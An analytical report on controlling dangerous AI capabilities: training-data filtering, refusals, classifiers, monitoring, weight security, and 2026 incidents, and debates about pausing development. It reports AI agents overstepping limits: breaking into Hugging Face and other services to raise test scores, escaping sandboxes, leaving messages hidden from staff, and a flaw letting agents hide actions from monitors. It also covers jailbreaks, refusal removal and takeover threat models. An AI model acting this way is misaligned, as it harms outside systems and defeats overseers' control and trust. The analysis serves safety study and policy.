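| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Without the cuts, the new model would have gained 57.2 points over its predecessor. The cuts removed 9.5 points, about a sixth of that gain. They doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3.

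Moonshot said it wanted to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. The cuts achieved that, since the released model scored below DeepSeek's and the uncut version would have scored above it. The cuts did much less to make the model safe for anyone to download.

The most plausible reason for the small effect is that hacking depends heavily on general ability. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what the program will do, write code and keep trying when an attempt fails. Good programmers need the same skills, so Moonshot had good reason to improve them. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. A model can also gain these skills by practicing in reinforcement learning, without reading anything about cyberattacks.

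Another possible reason is that Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so cuts to the new training data could not remove anything K3 had already learned. A developer that filtered its data from the start of pretraining might get a larger effect.

General ability isn't enough for advanced hacking. K3 did well on general benchmarks, but TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that in tests by government agencies it failed to run code of its choice in any of 41 tasks involving flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The strongest closed models succeeded in 20 on average. Something more specific seems to have held K3 back. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 largely on answers from Claude, from which Anthropic's filters would have removed advanced hacking. This is speculation,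 but it would mean that missing data can hold back even a model that programs well, at least until further training makes up for it.

The safe and dangerous skills are closely connected in a model from another Chinese company, Z.ai. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai rewarded the model for finding security flaws, which defenders need to do. The model then became better at building attacks than its designers had intended. A filter that removed only material about attacks would have left this training in place.

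Removal therefore seems to work better on facts than on skills. The Deep Ignorance models could not work out the results of virology experiments that were missing from their training data. But a strong programming model can work out a good deal about how to break software, and it can test its attempts by running them.

### Hard limits on what a model can do

Many developers treat removing dangerous abilities as part of alignment. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that it should be a separate goal, which they call capability control. Alignment depends on context, since a request that is fine in a classroom may be harmful elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting a harmful request as an educational one. Capability control instead sets limits that apply in every context, such as never giving detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal,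 no matter who asks or why.

They use the term for three layers of measures: choosing the training data, changing the model's weights or internal processing, and controlling the finished system's inputs, outputs and actions. So it covers both removing a capability and restricting its use. Siddiqui and colleagues defend hard limits as a backstop for when alignment fails, in answer to the objection that a perfectly aligned model would not need them.

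Each layer has a different weakness. Data filtering has to find nearly all the data that contributes to an ability, and nobody can reliably trace an ability back to the documents that produced it. Methods that change a trained model can work with an incomplete set of examples, but further training can often reverse them. Controls on the finished system can sometimes give firm guarantees, but anyone who holds the weights can bypass them. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore consider controlling the training data the strongest defence for open-weight models.

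Developers lack a good test for whether an ability has been removed from a model or only suppressed. If a model fails to answer, the ability may be gone, or the testers may not have tried hard enough. Nobody can yet certify that an ability is absent, so confidence in a removal should depend on the strength of the attacks that have failed to recover the ability.

### The overlap of dangerous and useful knowledge

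A common objection to removal is that the same knowledge has good and bad uses. Developing a vaccine and making a pathogen both require knowing a lot of virology. Siddiqui and colleagues discuss a stronger version, which they call the "Futility of Removal". In this version, knowledge in a large model is so interconnected that developers can't remove the dangerous parts without damaging the model's general reasoning.

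The experiments count against the strong version. Models lost much of their knowledge of the targeted subject (threat-related biology, medicine or viral proteins) but remained about as good at almost everything else. The experiments are less reassuring about neighbouring subjects. O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of their tests of ordinary knowledge because these overlap too much with the material they had removed, so their finding of no observed harm doesn't cover the fields whose scientists are most likely to miss that material.

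More precise filters would reduce the loss, as Rathi and Radford's results suggest. A developer could also keep two versions of the model and give the complete one only to people with a legitimate need. Removable modules would make this much cheaper. For models that people use through a service, O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement, in which the developer filters the training data and then lets trusted users connect the model to a library of the missing material. This would make use of a weakness of filtering, which is that a filtered model can still use documents supplied to it.

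These arrangements work only if someone can decide whom to trust, and they do not separate skills that are the same. Roland and colleagues accept that when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a wanted one, it may be impossible to separate the two cleanly by any method. Most people use AI so little for virology that a public model could do without much of it. But few customers would want a coding model that can't understand security flaws, and removing that understanding would also leave their software less secure.

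### Removed knowledge can return

The other common objection is that removal doesn't last. Even if nobody supplies the missing material, a model may work it out from what it still knows. Siddiqui and colleagues call this compositional generalisation, and warn that a model could combine harmless facts into a dangerous answer that appeared nowhere in its training data.

They reply that removal can be worth doing even if it only makes misuse harder. It will not stop a wealthy and determined attacker who has the weights and the data, but most attackers have limited money, skill and patience. This reply is fair for the novice in the pathogen example, who would have to find specialised material and know how to use it. It is weaker once the weights are public, because one skilled person could restore the ability and share the model with everyone else.

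This problem could get better or worse as models grow. Three of the research groups found that filtering opens a wider gap in larger models, but they disagree about how hard the gap is to close. As a share of the original training, the retraining needed to close it shrank as Rathi and Radford's language models grew, but increased with size in the protein models that Maiwald and colleagues tested. More capable models should also be better at working out knowledge that nobody taught them, but none of these experiments tested this at the level of today's leading systems.

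Siddiqui and colleagues think controls on the finished system are the best defence against answers a model works out for itself, because an output filter can block a dangerous answer wherever it came from.

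## Restricting the use of a capability the model keeps

A developer that cannot remove a dangerous ability, or wants to keep it because customers need it, can still limit who uses it and for what. The measures range from changing how the model responds to requests to protecting the computers that hold its weights. All of them leave the ability in place, so anyone who gets past them has full use of it.

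### Trained refusals

The first measure is to train the model to decline certain requests. The developer does this during post-training by giving the model examples of requests to refuse, or by having people or another AI model score its answers. If the training works, the hypothetical pathogen model declines when a novice asks for a laboratory protocol.

Refusals depend on the model recognising a harmful request from its wording. This is often impossible, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question. Training the model to refuse more readily stops more attackers but also blocks more researchers.

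Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview for policymakers from the GPT-4 period, reported that OpenAI cut GPT-4's rule-breaking answers by 82%. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing the model, yet users got past the safeguards within 24 hours. Developers now usually add further checks around a model instead of relying on refusals alone.

### Filters on requests and answers

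A filter is separate software, often a smaller AI model, that checks users' requests, the main model's answers, or both. It can block a dangerous answer that the main model would otherwise give, and the developer can improve the filter without retraining the main model.

Anthropic has published results for filters aimed mainly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 10,000 automatically generated attacks succeeded 86% of the time against an unfiltered model and 4.4% of the time against a filtered one. The filters also blocked an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. A later version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), wrongly blocked about 0.05% of ordinary traffic and added about 1% to the compute.

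Much of the saving came from checking in two stages. A cheap check looks at every conversation and passes the suspicious ones to a more expensive check. The added cost is

a + q × b

where a is the cost of the cheap check, b is the cost of the expensive one, and q is the share of conversations that reach it. If a is 0.1% of the compute used to run the model, b is 50% and q is 2%, the total is 1.1%. Running the expensive check on everything would cost 50%. OpenAI announced a similar arrangement for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it introduced in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that a larger model reviews the higher-risk conversations and can withhold an answer.

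Even a low false-alarm rate blocks many harmless requests on a large service. Suppose a company receives ten million requests a day, of which 100 come from people seeking help with weapons. A filter with a false-alarm rate of 0.05% would block about 5,000 harmless requests. If it caught 95 of the dangerous ones, about 98% of the requests it blocked would be harmless, so the company could not treat a single blocked request as strong evidence of bad intent.

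Filtering is harder for hacking than for weapons. Most customers never ask about nerve agents, but programmers ask about security flaws every day in order to fix them.

### Account monitoring and vetted access

Monitoring an account over time gives the company better evidence than one blocked request does. Clifford describes how a user who keeps triggering a filter might get a warning, then reduced access, then a ban. The company can also use monitoring to learn about new kinds of misuse and improve its other safeguards.

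This approach lets some misuse happen before the company responds, so it works best against people who need many attempts and poorly when a single answer is enough to do serious harm. It also assumes that a banned user can't just open another account. Monitoring reduces users' privacy, although a company can study patterns of misuse without its staff reading individual conversations.

With vetted access, the company checks users before giving them a less restricted model. It might give a biosecurity laboratory a version with fewer filters, while the public gets the restricted version. This solves part of the problem with refusals, because the company knows who is asking as well as what they asked. But somebody has to verify each user's identity and purpose, and approved users have to protect their accounts and handle the answers carefully. A dishonest employee at an approved laboratory could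 also pass the answers to others.

### Staged release

A developer can also release a model to a few users first and admit more over time. The Journal (2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 Sol to a "small group of trusted partners" approved by the Trump administration, which had asked for the restriction. OpenAI accepted this as a temporary step and expected to widen access within weeks, but it did not want government control over access to become the long-term default.

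Anthropic took a different approach the same month. It released a safer version of Mythos, its model with the strongest hacking abilities, and called the release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Early users can report faults in the model while few people have it, and defenders can use it to fix their own software before attackers get the same help. These benefits depend on the early period being long enough and on no other company releasing an equally capable model in the meantime. After general release, the developer has to rely on its other safeguards.

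### Protecting the weights

The remaining measure is to stop anyone from copying the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker the developer could probably keep out.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
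| 3 | Criminal groups and company insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies on routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The attacker's budget grows by a factor of ten or a hundred at each level. In 2024, RAND considered level 5 out of reach and thought developers would need years of work and government help to achieve it. A company at level 3 could therefore stop most criminals but should expect to lose its weights to a determined major power.

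RAND's scale measures attackers partly by how many skilled people they have. With AI agents that can hack, a small group can do work that once needed a large team, so defences that met level 3 in 2024 may now stop fewer attackers than RAND expected.

Stronger security also slows research. Developers have to keep the weights on fewer machines, give fewer employees access to them, and require approval for more of the software that runs alongside them. Companies competing to release models therefore have a reason to delay these measures.

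### What remains once someone else has the weights

Filters, account bans and identity checks don't restrict the use of a copy of the weights on another machine. The copy is still trained to refuse, but that training is cheap to remove. Clifford cites a study in which researchers undid the refusal training in several of Meta's Llama models for less than $200.

For an open-weight model, the most important use restriction is deciding whether and when to publish the weights. The developer could offer the model through a service for six months before publishing them, which would give defenders time to prepare.

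Theft of the weights removes the same safeguards, and the developer may not know it has happened. In that case, the developer will go on assuming that its filters and account checks cover every user, and it can't warn hospitals or software makers in advance, as it could if it were publishing the weights itself.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

A government can quickly restrict an existing model while one company controls it. On June 12, the US Commerce Department used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that evening. DW reports that American officials were worried that advanced models could find software flaws, which foreign militaries and intelligence services could exploit.

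The models returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), so the withdrawal lasted 19 days. During the withdrawal, Singh (2026) reported that Anthropic was in a legal and regulatory battle with the government.

The order was a fast and reversible way to limit use. The government needed only one company to comply and did not have to negotiate a treaty or inspect chips. But the order was crude, because American customers lost the models along with everyone else, including any who were using them to repair security flaws.

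The order left the weights in place, so a thief could still have stolen them. The same order for an open-weight model would have had little effect on anyone who had already downloaded it.

The government's influence soon extended to unreleased models. Cybersecurity News (2026) connects the dispute with Anthropic to OpenAI's decision, later in June, to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the government described its framework as voluntary.

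### Incidents during testing

The June restrictions determined which customers could use GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, Sol took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face from inside OpenAI, with no customer involved. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the role of Sol and a more advanced, unreleased model in the attack.

OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems to get material that raised their scores. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models were responsible. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, recounts that Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police before it knew the source. The breach was serious, although the immediate damage was limited, and similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much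 worse.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, adds that the models hacked four other services, which OpenAI had not named. OpenAI staff later disclosed that the agents had been working together for months before the attack. Employees had not known about the messages the agents left for one another.

OpenAI had already run into problems with another internal model, which could work on a task for a long time. OpenAI found that earlier models usually stopped when they reached a restriction, while this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox, the restricted environment it ran in. OpenAI shut down internal access to the model. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI then changed the model's training, built tests from the failures and added a monitor that could pause a session for the user to review. When OpenAI replayed some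 of the earlier cases, the new controls caught far more unwanted actions.

Anthropic had similar problems. In April, according to Booth, it disclosed that a version of Mythos in internal use had gained unauthorised access. The company found out when the model emailed a researcher. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four more incidents, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

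In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal the behaviour in these four cases.

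ABC News noted in August that OpenAI's models were the only ones in the recent incidents to escape a closed test. In the other cases, which also involved Meta, the developer had given the model internet access, deliberately or by accident. Better isolation would address OpenAI's failure, whereas Anthropic first needed to check that its test environment matched what it had told the models. Neither fix would teach a model to stop when it reached a real system.

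Outside testers also saw such behaviour. During a routine cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute, recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorised actions on the internet and behaved in ways that may have been deceptive, according to an August report mentioned in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026).

### Government websites and the September escape

In September, OpenAI disclosed several incidents from the summer involving agents that searched US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the agents went beyond their instructions while gathering and distributing information. In one case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online.

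In another case, OpenAI's agents gathered only public information from the Department of Education. The AI evaluator Transluce separately reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack one of the department's websites, but OpenAI did not confirm this. OpenAI warned the agencies concerned. The Securities and Exchange Commission said nobody had accessed nonpublic information, and the Department of Education found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases.

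These incidents did much less harm than the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still called the company's most severe. But the agents in these incidents were doing ordinary research, so the problem was not limited to models taking hacking tests.

The other September incident happened during a training run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that an agent got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) dates the escape to September 20 and reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed, but KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates it to September 2.

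A model can cause an incident before its training is finished. During reinforcement learning, it practises tasks, often by running programs and using other software. If its isolation fails, it can affect outside systems. Safeguards that begin only after training would not prevent this.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in response to these problems. The table draws on the company's account, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, and on press reports.

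| | First pause | Second pause |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | August 18, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Main reasons | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that the unreleased model Astra had critical hacking ability | The escape during training, amid wider concern about agents exceeding their instructions |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, the largest planned run, and many uses of Astra | Training, evaluation and tool-based use of the most capable models |
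| How long | Two weeks for the models meant for release. The largest run was still on hold on August 18 | About six days after the announcement, with training resuming on October 1 |
| What had to come first | Stronger isolation and monitoring, and more evidence of alignment | Confidence that additional safeguards were in place |

OpenAI's first response to the Hugging Face attack was narrower than a training pause. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way of running code, then decided case by case which work could resume.

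OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. It could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical" ability, which an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Lieu, a California congressman, describes as launching attacks on well-defended systems autonomously, without instructions on how to do it. Forlini reports that OpenAI's safety framework had committed it to pausing development in that case, so the company was partly following a rule it had already set.

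Smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the pause, partly to test the new safeguards, and so did work on products. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the company did not answer questions about when the slowdown began.

Before restarting the largest run, OpenAI wanted to check its safeguards and collect more evidence that its models were aligned. Work involving Astra also had to move to more secure environments, and safety research went first. OpenAI did not publish a test score or other measurable standard for restarting the run.

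OpenAI previously monitored the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, but not every run that used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tool-based evaluation of models at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, it monitors every use that involves tools.

The system works in stages, like the filters companies use for their customers. Small detectors check the model's internal activity for every token it produces. They send anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If the alert suggests a serious security breach, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

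An agent that takes one action every ten seconds can take 360 actions in an hour, and a group of 100 such agents can take 36,000. This monitoring might have shortened the Hugging Face attack considerably, but isolation would still have to prevent the most damaging actions from succeeding.

The monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the activity it checks, far more than the 1% reported for Anthropic's customer filters. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a long session with tools gives the monitor much more to examine than a short conversation. Still, 20% is a significant expense for a company that runs many agents, and it gives the company a financial reason to leave lower-risk work unmonitored. Outside experts in Forlini's report estimated that investigating the Hugging Face attack may have used $4 million to $15 million worth of computing.

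**The second pause.** Whichever date is correct, the September escape happened after OpenAI had announced stronger isolation. Two weeks of preparation had not been enough to make training secure. The escape doesn't show that the August measures were useless, though, because OpenAI was still introducing them and it contained the escape.

During part of the second pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before training resumed. The exercise uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many other companies use, and Brotli has since released updated versions. OpenAI also barred internet access during frontier training.

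OpenAI expects to pause again as new problems appear. By late October, it had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents that it found in a review of past activity.

### Why safeguards for customers missed these incidents

Most measures that developers use at release are designed for dangers that come from users. A request filter screens for harmful questions, but no customer had asked Sol to attack Hugging Face. Vetting would have approved the people running the test, because they were OpenAI employees doing their jobs. Protecting the weights from theft would not have helped either, because the models caused harm from inside the company.

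Testers also have good reason to remove some of the safeguards, because a test of whether a model can hack is misleading if the model refuses to try. The most dangerous version of a model may therefore be the one being tested, so the test environment needs stronger isolation than the public service to make up for the missing refusals.

An employee told Booth that OpenAI carefully monitored internal agents on its coding platform, but that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that also lacked monitoring by default. Extending the monitoring was expensive but possible, which suggests that at least part of the failure came from the company's priorities rather than the limits of monitoring.

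Experts disagree about how much developers could achieve by isolating AI systems better. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure". She contrasted technology companies with nuclear plants, which often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. Her comparison suggests that developers have not taken obvious precautions. The OpenAI employee was less hopeful, because nobody can patch every weakness that a creative AI might find.

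Both could be right about different periods. Physical disconnection would probably have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI's decision to bar internet access during frontier training moves toward this. But companies want models that can browse, write software and operate other systems, so they will eventually have to train or test them in realistic settings. A disconnected model could still give employees harmful code or misleading results, so people would have to check its output before using it elsewhere.

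Monitoring also has weaknesses. Forlini points out that a model's written reasoning does not always show its real goals, though OpenAI says it designed its training to reduce the chance of models hiding them. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but Reuters reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

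Outsiders have similar difficulty judging the pauses. 刘 describes online commentators who called OpenAI's security work a black box and asked what evidence would show that a model had met the new requirements. Some suspected that a company could use safety to explain a disappointing training run. There is no evidence that OpenAI did so, and it had a well-documented attack to respond to, but outsiders could not easily tell whether a pause was for safety or to cover for a disappointing run.

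California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to report a critical safety incident only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property losses. Booth reports that OpenAI therefore had no legal duty to disclose the Hugging Face attack, and that no law governed the security of internal deployments. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, said that an earlier version would have required disclosure, but that lobbying by OpenAI and others weakened it.

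OpenAI paused while under commercial pressure. Its revenue grew by 18% in the second quarter of 2026, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and 刘 reports that some investors were disappointed. Altman said the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would act alone in the meantime. OpenAI's rivals could keep training during both pauses, and OpenAI alone decided when each ended.

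## Which strategy should carry more weight

Governments and developers can use both strategies, but with limited money, expert staff and political support, they have to decide which to rely on more. The fullest case for prevention comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff worry most about losing control of superintelligence. Most people who prefer capability limits, or defences outside AI, are thinking about misuse. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which dangerous system matters most.

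### The argument for prevention

The argument for relying mainly on prevention needs four premises:

1. Some AI systems could cause a catastrophe whatever limits people put on them.
2. Nobody can confirm beforehand that the limits on such a system will hold.
3. If the limits fail, nobody can undo the result.
4. Governments can stop the training.

If all four are true, a government that relies on limits is accepting a risk of permanent disaster that it could have avoided.

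### Systems that no limit could hold

MIRI's *The Problem* argues that to finish long and difficult tasks, an AI has to keep finding ways around obstacles, as the chess program Stockfish does when an opponent blocks its plan. People who try to shut the system down or change its goal are also obstacles. MIRI therefore concludes that a superintelligence with the wrong goal would resist its operators even if it had no malice or survival instinct.

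Such a system would also be very hard to resist. As a minimum, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. In one week, they would do about 192 years of thinking at ordinary speed. MIRI accepts that experiments and construction would slow them down, but human guards would still have very little time to react.

Neither kind of capability limit works well against this. Removing a capability only works if the dangerous part is separate from the rest, and MIRI thinks the same persistence and planning make the system both useful and dangerous. A use restriction could be as strict as burying the computer underground with no network connection, but then nobody would benefit from the system. Developers build these systems to act in the world, so they would always have a reason to loosen the restriction.

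The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this picture in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect organisations to trust AI with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. They treat deception by AI as an engineering problem and note that developers can detect it by examining a model's internals and using other AI.

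MIRI answers that a sufficiently capable system would behave well in unimportant jobs in order to get important ones, so its behavior in the unimportant jobs would reveal little about what it would do in the important ones. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people could control advanced AI without aligning it. The 2026 incidents give each side some support. OpenAI's agents entered outside systems that nobody had decided to trust them with, but they did limited damage and people stopped them. A far more capable system might be harder to stop.

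MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at more than 90% if governments don't respond aggressively. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody has a sound basis for any such number, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model. They call the risk "speculative", meaning that it may turn out to be zero, and compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Those measurements didn't make an impact more likely, but developers learn about advanced AI partly by building it, which can increase the danger. Prevention can also be justified at a probability far below 90%.

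### Testing safeguards before they matter

The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* argues that safety tests before release come too late and miss too much. Users can add abilities after release, a model might recognise a test and hide what it can do, and someone might steal the model before it is released. The Centre wants governments to define which systems are too risky to develop, and to require safety guarantees before development begins. Most of its examples involve early chatbots, but the 2026 incidents during testing and training support its point about timing. However, a strict demand for guarantees would work much like a ban, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet.

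Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* uses space probes to explain why testing may not be enough. NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was fuel and oxidiser vapour that leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes over eleven months of weightlessness and exploded. The engineers understood the physics and had experience from earlier probes, but no test on Earth reproduced eleven months in space. Similarly, developers can safely test only AI systems too weak to defeat them, but they need their safeguards to work on a superintelligence that could.

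Critics in the LessWrong discussion of *The Problem* accept that the two situations differ, but question whether the differences matter. A machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia even though the two places differ. If abilities grow gradually, developers can repair failures at one level and see whether the repairs still work at the next. One participant thought three years of roughly human-level AI, before anything clearly superhuman, would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* adds that human-level AI could start by building a slightly more capable successor that people could still trust, so it might not have to align a superintelligence directly.

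A defender of MIRI's view replied with a thought experiment. Suppose two dozen things change when AI becomes able to defeat people. Researchers might observe 12 of them in weaker systems and foresee half of the rest, which would leave six surprises. If each surprise had an independent 10% chance of breaking the safeguards, the chance that the safeguards survived all six would be

0.9^6 = 0.53

With a 1% chance for each, it would be 0.94. Nobody has measured either figure. So MIRI is right that nobody can confirm beforehand that the limits will hold, but this doesn't show that they will probably fail. How much the uncertainty should worry people depends on how much harm a failure would do.

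### Failures that nobody can undo

In 1982, engineers sent a software update to the Viking 1 lander on Mars to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the lander's antenna, and they never regained contact. Yudkowsky uses this example to argue that a method of correcting mistakes can itself break. Developers rely on being able to retrain a model or shut it down. If a model could take that ability away, they could not use anything they learned from the failure.

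People can recover from most AI failures. OpenAI repaired its test environments and resumed training after both of its pauses. Yudkowsky accepts that people could recover from many mistakes, and his argument concerns only the most severe ones. A pandemic that began with help from an AI model would fall between these extremes, because the deaths would be permanent but the survivors could improve their defences before another attack.

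A harder objection is that prevention could also do permanent harm. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four ways the world might handle advanced AI and rates each on the risk that harmful values or institutions become permanent, for example under a worldwide dictatorship.

| Approach | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Permanent bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
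| Countries build the means to halt AI, then halt it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| The US government races to build superintelligence | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies continue with little government control | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Rival states threaten to sabotage each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The halt does best, but it still gets a medium rating in the last column because governments that can find and stop AI projects anywhere could abuse that power. Barnett and Scher also list delayed benefits from AI as a drawback and call the halt "not a complete strategy", because people would still have to work out how to resume development safely. The ratings are their judgements, and the low ones apply only if the halt works. Their appendix lists the halt's political and technical feasibility as assumptions that readers may dispute.

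### Whether governments could stop the training

Scher and colleagues thought their draft agreement was technically sufficient but lacked political support. MIRI's immediate request is for an "off switch". Governments would track the hardware, confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites and agree on who could order a shutdown. They could do all this without yet halting any AI work. A government that doubts the risk of extinction might still want an off switch for smaller emergencies, such as AI systems caught in a loop that floods the internet with traffic.

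Others have proposed slowing development instead of halting it. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July proposal for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. A slowdown could be easier to agree on than a halt because companies could keep working. But each country would still have to check that the other was complying, which would require much of the same verification.

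### Nuclear, biological and cryptographic research

Nuclear weapons are the most encouraging precedent for prevention. About 190 countries have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Inspectors can look for uranium mines, enrichment plants and reactors, which are hard to hide. Secrecy also helped in the early years. Officials could recognise the most sensitive facts, such as the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, and rivals without them had to run slow, expensive experiments.

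Enforcing nuclear nonproliferation has still taken a permanent inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* The first attempt at international control failed. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its bombs once a system was in place to stop other countries from building them. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first, and it tested its own bomb in 1949. The United States and China could easily get stuck on the same question of who gives up an advantage first.

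A ban without inspections can be broken in secret, as happened with biological weapons. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned countries from developing them but included no system for checking compliance. The Soviet Union signed it but ran a secret programme for about two decades, with tens of thousands of staff at dozens of sites.

Biologists have had more success with short voluntary pauses. In 1974 a group of American researchers called for a halt to some genetic-engineering experiments, and a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules the following year. In 2012 scientists paused certain experiments on how H5N1 bird flu spreads between mammals, initially for 60 days and eventually for about a year. But the earlier pause covered only the scientists who chose to take part, and Soviet scientists continued their genetic-engineering work during it.

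The history of cryptography is much less encouraging. The US government classed encryption as a munition in 1954 and restricted its export. Academics published powerful new methods in the 1970s, and in the 1990s a programmer released free encryption software on the internet. Protesters printed an encryption algorithm on T-shirts, and a federal court ruled in 1996 that source code is protected speech. Businesses also needed strong encryption for online payments. By 2000 the government had dropped most of its restrictions.

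The largest AI training runs resemble uranium enrichment because they need huge numbers of physical chips from a few suppliers, but training methods spread as easily as encryption software, and many businesses want them. These precedents give some support to controlling the largest runs, provided that inspectors have access. They give much less support to controlling small runs or to banning research, which the draft agreement would eventually depend on.

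### The argument for capability limits

The argument for relying mainly on capability limits also has four premises:

1. Dangerous abilities come with useful and protective ones, so preventing the training sacrifices both.
2. Nobody can tell exactly which training runs will produce dangerous systems.
3. Prevention needs nearly every developer to comply and may concentrate power.
4. Developers can improve limits with experience.

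### Losing useful and protective abilities

Programmers have long used automated tools called fuzzers, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to find its flaws. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, fuzzers have outperformed people for years and are free for attackers to download, but they are now used mainly for defense. Defenders have better access to their own systems and can fix a flaw before anyone exploits it. Google has added language models to its fuzzing tools and found more flaws. If governments stopped developers from training models that can find flaws, defenders would lose those models, while a determined attacker might train one anyway.

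This argument against prevention also counts against some capability limits. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most attempts to remove abilities that have both good and bad uses. They also expect trained refusals to fail, since a model's input often doesn't show what a request is for. They would put the main defences outside the model, in email scanners, better software maintenance and checks on orders for biological materials.

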